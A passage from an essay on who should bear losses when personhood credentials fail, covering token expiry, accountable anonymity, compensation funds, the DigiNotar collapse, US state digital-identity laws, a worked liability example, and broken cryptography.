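Porcelli uses expiry instead of cancelling tokens. The issuer changes its key at the end of each period, and every token signed with the old key stops working. If the period is 30 days and a thief copies someone's tokens on the third day, the thief can use them for another 27. A shorter period limits the damage but makes people renew more often, which will be hardest for those who struggle with technology.

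Another approach is to make anonymity conditional. In *Lacan*, Takada, Yoshinaka and colleagues (2026) describe a network protocol in which a sender stays anonymous only while she keeps to a contract with the receiver. They write that reconciling anonymity with accountability "remains far from reality" in existing systems. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on identity for AI agents in China, traces a similar idea to the cryptographers Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, who in 2001 designed anonymous credentials with an optional manager who can recover a user's identity. Several organisations could share that role, so that none could unmask a user alone.

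This would help Ana more than any ban. With a court order, she could learn the name of the person who enrolled, though that person might be another victim whose phone was stolen. The same paper discusses work from 2022 which warned that a manager could improperly lift a user's anonymity without the user noticing. That work called for safeguards against framing innocent people, and for accountability for the manager as well as the user.

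A manager is also one more party that can fail. If its keys leaked, thieves could connect names to years of activity on forums and dating sites, and the claims would be far more serious than those over Discord's passport photos. A credential with a manager is not a personhood credential as Adler and colleagues define it, because somebody can trace its holder.

A pooled fund would repay victims without having to find out whether the holder, a thief or the issuer was to blame. Motor insurance has long had such funds. EU countries must have a body that compensates people injured by unidentified drivers, and in Britain insurers jointly pay for a similar one. Issuers or services could likewise pay a small levy on each use of a credential.

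The motor funds also show the main risk, which is fraudulent claims. EU law lets countries refuse to pay for property damage caused by an unidentified vehicle, because anyone with a dented car could blame a driver who had vanished. Two friends with personhood credentials could stage a fake sale just as easily. A fund would need to require a police report and proof of payment, and probably leave part of the loss with the victim. It should also charge higher fees to issuers with bad records, so that careful issuers don't subsidise careless ones. This is possible if each proof reveals its issuer.

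### Certificate companies and DigiNotar

Companies that issue website certificates have faced similar questions for about thirty years. A certificate confirms that a public key belongs to a particular website, and browsers use it to check that a visitor has reached the real site. Visitors rely on the issuing company without having chosen it, as Ana relied on the marketplace's vendor.

These companies limit their liability heavily. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, accepts no liability in its terms. Industry rules are stricter for "extended validation" certificates, for which the company checks the legal identity of the site's owner. Those rules have long prohibited companies from capping their liability below $2,000 per victim per certificate, and have required them to have insurance or very large reserves. Some companies advertise warranties of a million dollars or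 more, but the conditions are narrow and payments seem extremely rare.

The real sanction comes from browser makers, who decide which certificate companies to trust. In the summer of 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch company, to issue more than 500 false certificates. One covered Google's websites, and someone used it to spy on about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not warn the public. After an Iranian user noticed the false Google certificate in late August, browser makers stopped trusting the company within days. It went bankrupt on 20 September.

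This protected internet users quickly but compensated nobody. An Iranian whose email the attackers had read had little hope of compensation from a bankrupt company in the Netherlands. The Dutch government, which used DigiNotar's certificates for its own websites, had to take over the company's operations and replace the certificates. A higher limit on liability would have made no difference, because the company had no money left to pay.

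Personhood issuers would face the same sanction. Porcelli's design has a public list of accepted issuers, and sites that use the list stop accepting an issuer once its key is removed. But honest holders then lose their tokens too. In a user study, *Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation* (2025), some participants wanted a single issuer, such as the government, as a clear point of trust. Others preferred several issuers that could flag each other's misuse. Having several issuers makes it easier to drop a bad one, because users can get a credential elsewhere. With a single state issuer, victims at least know whom to sue, and the state will not go bankrupt as DigiNotar did.

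After DigiNotar, Google and others developed public logs of certificates, which let the owner of a website spot a false certificate in its name. Such logs can't do the same for personhood credentials, because a false credential names nobody who could notice it. Issuers could publish how many people they have enrolled, and Porcelli points out that this would reveal no names. Those totals would expose a tax office with two million credential holders in a country of 1.3 million adults, but not one that had enrolled 200 impostors.

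### What American states have put into law

Virginia tried to settle issuers' liability in 2015. SecureIDNews' *Virginia first state to enact digital identity law* reports that legislators had studied the subject for four years and that identity providers' liability was the main sticking point. SecureIDNews' *Va. digital identity law positions citizen identity as foundation of cybersecurity policy* reports that an American Bar Association study had found liability so unpredictable that the market treated the risks of commercial credentials as uninsurable.

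Under Virginia's *Electronic Identity Management Act*, an issuer is liable if it breaks the state's standards, its contracts or the rules of the scheme it belongs to. If it complies with all of them, it is liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It is never liable merely because the holder or someone else misused the credential. State bodies keep their immunity from lawsuits, so a state that issues credentials itself may owe nothing even if it breaks its own standards.

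The act also helps banks, because a credential issued according to the rules automatically counts as a "commercially reasonable" security procedure, the test for who bears the loss from a fraudulent wire. If a thief uses a customer's credential to wire $40,000 out of her account, the issuer and the bank may both have a defence, which would leave the loss with the customer.

The Virginia act concerns credentials that identify people. Its rules would be much harder to apply to a personhood credential, because the victim would have to show that the issuer broke the standards in issuing a credential that nobody can find.

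*Utah SB 275* (2026), in force since 6 May, comes closer to the aims of personhood credentials. It creates a voluntary digital identity that lets people reveal only selected facts about themselves, such as being over 18. The state may not track where they use it. Everyone who handles it must have "state-of-the-art safeguards", but Byte Back's *Utah SB 275's Digital Identity Bill of Rights* (2026) explains that businesses, including verification vendors, have these duties only if they choose to take part.

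Utah's attorney general can sue for damages on behalf of people harmed by a breach of the act. That is better for victims than a fine, but it depends on the attorney general taking up their case, and the act has no rule for fraud losses. Evidence may also be scarce, because the log of where someone used the identity is in their digital wallet. Only the holder can read or delete the log, so a fraudster could erase it.

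Idaho's 2026 act restricting compulsory digital identity went less far because legislators dropped fixed damages from the final version, according to Biometric Update's *Idaho law limits use of digital ID, bans compelled adoption*.

### Testing the rules on 200 fakes

An invented example shows how liability rules affect what a company spends on prevention. A verification vendor makes 10 million checks a year and passes 200 fakes, each of which costs a victim €2,000, for a total of €400,000. For €100,000 a year, or one cent per check, the vendor could improve its software and halve the number of fakes that pass. This would prevent €200,000 of losses a year, so the improvement is worthwhile.

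The vendor's contracts limit its total liability to €50,000 a year. That limit is the same whether 200 fakes pass or 100, so the vendor has no financial reason to buy the improvement. Its clients might pay the extra cent if they had to repay the victims, but they would struggle to tell whether the checks had improved. One check in 50,000 goes wrong, so a bank that buys 200,000 checks a year expects four fakes from this vendor and two from a better one, and it could easily see either number from either vendor by chance.

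**Proof of fault.** US judges often consider it careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would probably prevent, as the vendor did. But each victim must also show that the improvement would have stopped the fake that harmed her, which is exactly 50% likely. English and American courts normally require more than 50%, so all 200 victims could lose even though the vendor was plainly careless.

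If the vendor kept the images, an expert could run the improved software on them and see which 100 fakes it would have caught. This test is impossible if the vendor deleted the images to protect users' privacy, or if the issuer of a personhood credential can't find that credential.

**Presumed fault.** EU law presumes that qualified trust service providers are at fault. Under such a rule, victims would not have to prove carelessness, and a vendor that had turned down a worthwhile improvement could hardly prove it had been careful. But victims might still have to show that the carelessness caused their losses, which brings back the 50% problem. To get the vendor to buy the improvement, legislators would have to presume causation too.

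**Strict product liability** makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces EU rules from 1985. According to the European Parliament's summary, it covers software and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers cannot limit this liability to victims by contract. If the vendor were strictly liable for all 200 fakes, with no cap, it would save €200,000 by spending €100,000.

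However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data that the victim did not use for work. It does not cover pure financial loss or a privacy breach alone, so none of the 200 victims could use it. Someone injured by a date who had passed a dating site's check with a false face might have a claim, but would have to show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A system that stops nearly every fake may well be safe enough.

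Excluding financial loss is odd for software whose main job is to prevent it. The best argument for the exclusion is that such losses have no natural limit. One fake might cost €2,000, while another might open an account that receives millions. In the example, the average loss is only four cents per check, which clients could easily afford, but a single very large loss might bankrupt a small vendor. Strict liability up to a fixed amount per victim would answer much of this objection.

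**Fixed sharing.** British banks split the cost of refunds equally. The vendor would buy the improvement only if it had to bear more than half of every loss. If the vendor, the bank and the marketplace each paid a third, the improvement would save each of them about €67,000, so none would spend €100,000 on it alone. Together they would save €200,000, but they would have to agree to share the cost of the improvement. Such an agreement is realistic for three companies with contracts, but much less so for an issuer that does not know which services accept its credentials.

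**Reliance rules.** California's age law protects both the companies that send the age signal and the developers that trust it. If the law shielded the bank and the marketplace while contracts still limited the vendor's liability, the victims would bear at least €350,000 of the €400,000. They are the only people in the example who can't buy better software. A reliance rule is fair to victims only if the party that made the check remains fully liable. Under Virginia's rules, an issuer would have to buy the improvement if the state's standard required it, so prevention depends on how quickly officials update the standard.

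**Compulsory insurance.** An insurer that covers many vendors can see which ones let more fakes through, but a single bank can't. If the insurer reduced the premium by anything close to €200,000 for a vendor with better software, the vendor would buy that software. Insurance would also pay victims after a bankruptcy like DigiNotar's. But liability insurance pays only if the vendor is liable, so it can't replace a clear rule on who owes what. It also works best for losses that are frequent, small and unconnected, like the 200 fakes. A broken issuer key could cause thousands of losses at once.

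### If the cryptography fails

Adler and colleagues base personhood credentials on their view that AI could not pass as a person offline or break state-of-the-art cryptography. They wrote that neither people nor AI systems had an efficient way to solve some of the mathematical problems that protect this cryptography.

The second assumption can fail without warning. Estonia's identity cards used a well-established cryptographic method, but researchers found a faster way to work out their private keys because of how the chips generated them. If an AI system, or a person using one, found a weakness in the method itself, every issuer that relied on it would be vulnerable.

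A broken key would be more serious for a personhood issuer than for Estonia. Each Estonian card had its own key, so an attacker would have had to spend $20,000 or more to copy each one. Porcelli's issuer uses one signing key at a time for everyone's tokens, so breaking that key would let an attacker make any number of tokens. Changing the key frequently helps, because the attacker has to break each new key.

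Such an attack would break the key but would not reveal who had visited which site, because the type of signature Porcelli uses hides the token from the issuer without relying on a hard mathematical problem. The false tokens, however, would look exactly like real ones. Sites might notice them only if they pooled their records and counted more different tokens than the issuer had signed.

An issuer would probably defend itself by arguing that its security was state of the art. The new product liability directive gives manufacturers a defence of this kind if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In case C-300/95 (1997), on the old directive, the EU Court of Justice held that only knowledge that was accessible at the time counts. A weakness that its discoverers had kept secret would hardly be accessible, so an issuer that knew nothing of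 it would have a good defence.

Official warnings weaken that defence. Under the new directive, a manufacturer must take account of new knowledge for as long as it controls the product, for example through updates. An issuer that kept using an old method long after governments had urged everyone to switch could not easily claim the danger was unknown. Courts are likely to reason similarly in negligence cases, which, unlike the directive, can sometimes cover financial losses. Utah's duty to have "state-of-the-art safeguards" should also become stricter as knowledge advances.

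Virginia, by contrast, judges an issuer by the standards in place when it issued the credential. An issuer that complied in January would keep its protection in December, even if someone broke the method in June.

Secrecy about security weaknesses makes it harder for victims to get compensation. People who discover a weakness often keep the details to themselves until it is fixed, so that criminals can't use them. An issuer might therefore fail because of a weakness it could not have known about. It would not have been careless, so a fault-based rule would give the victims nothing. Only strict liability that covered financial loss, or a compensation fund, would pay them. A single forged key could produce more claims than an issuer, its insurer or a modest fund could meet, and the state would have to decide whether to cover the rest.
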